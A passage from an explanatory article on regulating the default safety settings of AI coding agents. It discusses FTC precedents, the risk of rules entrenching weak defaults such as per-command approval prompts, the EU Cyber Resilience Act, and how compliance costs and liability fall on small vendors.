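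The investigation concerns consumer protection, but it could still cover harm to people who are not customers. In 2021 the FTC banned the company behind SpyFone, a phone-monitoring app, from the surveillance business, although the people harmed were those being monitored, not the app's customers. The FTC has also challenged default settings. In 2011 it took action against FrostWire, whose file-sharing app could expose users' private files by default. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order that lasts for many years. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

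### Could rules make defaults worse?

One objection is that a rule can preserve a poor default after a better one becomes available. A law written in 2025 might have required coding agents to ask before every command. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so the law would have kept the weaker protection. Regulators have slowed a safer default before, when Britain's competition authority held up Chrome's plan to block tracking cookies. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

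A rule can avoid much of this problem if it specifies the result and lets the vendor choose the method. Product liability does this by making vendors pay for damage, and the Cyber Resilience Act does it by requiring a secure default without prescribing approval prompts. The drawback is that a vendor may not know whether its sandbox is good enough until a regulator or court decides. Technical standards could settle the question, but they could also go out of date.

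Rules can also favour large firms. If a security assessment costs $500,000, a vendor with 100,000 customers pays $5 per customer, while one with 100 million pays half a cent. The Cyber Resilience Act lets small firms use simplified documentation, which reduces part of that burden. Exempting them from the security requirements would be harder to justify, because a small vendor's agent can do as much harm per customer as a large vendor's, and the exemption would let small vendors undercut safer rivals.

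Liability alone is a weak incentive for a small vendor. A start-up with $1 million cannot pay for $50 million of damage, so most of the loss would fall on the victims unless the start-up had insurance. A duty to ship a safer default applies before anyone gets hurt, when the start-up can still afford to comply.
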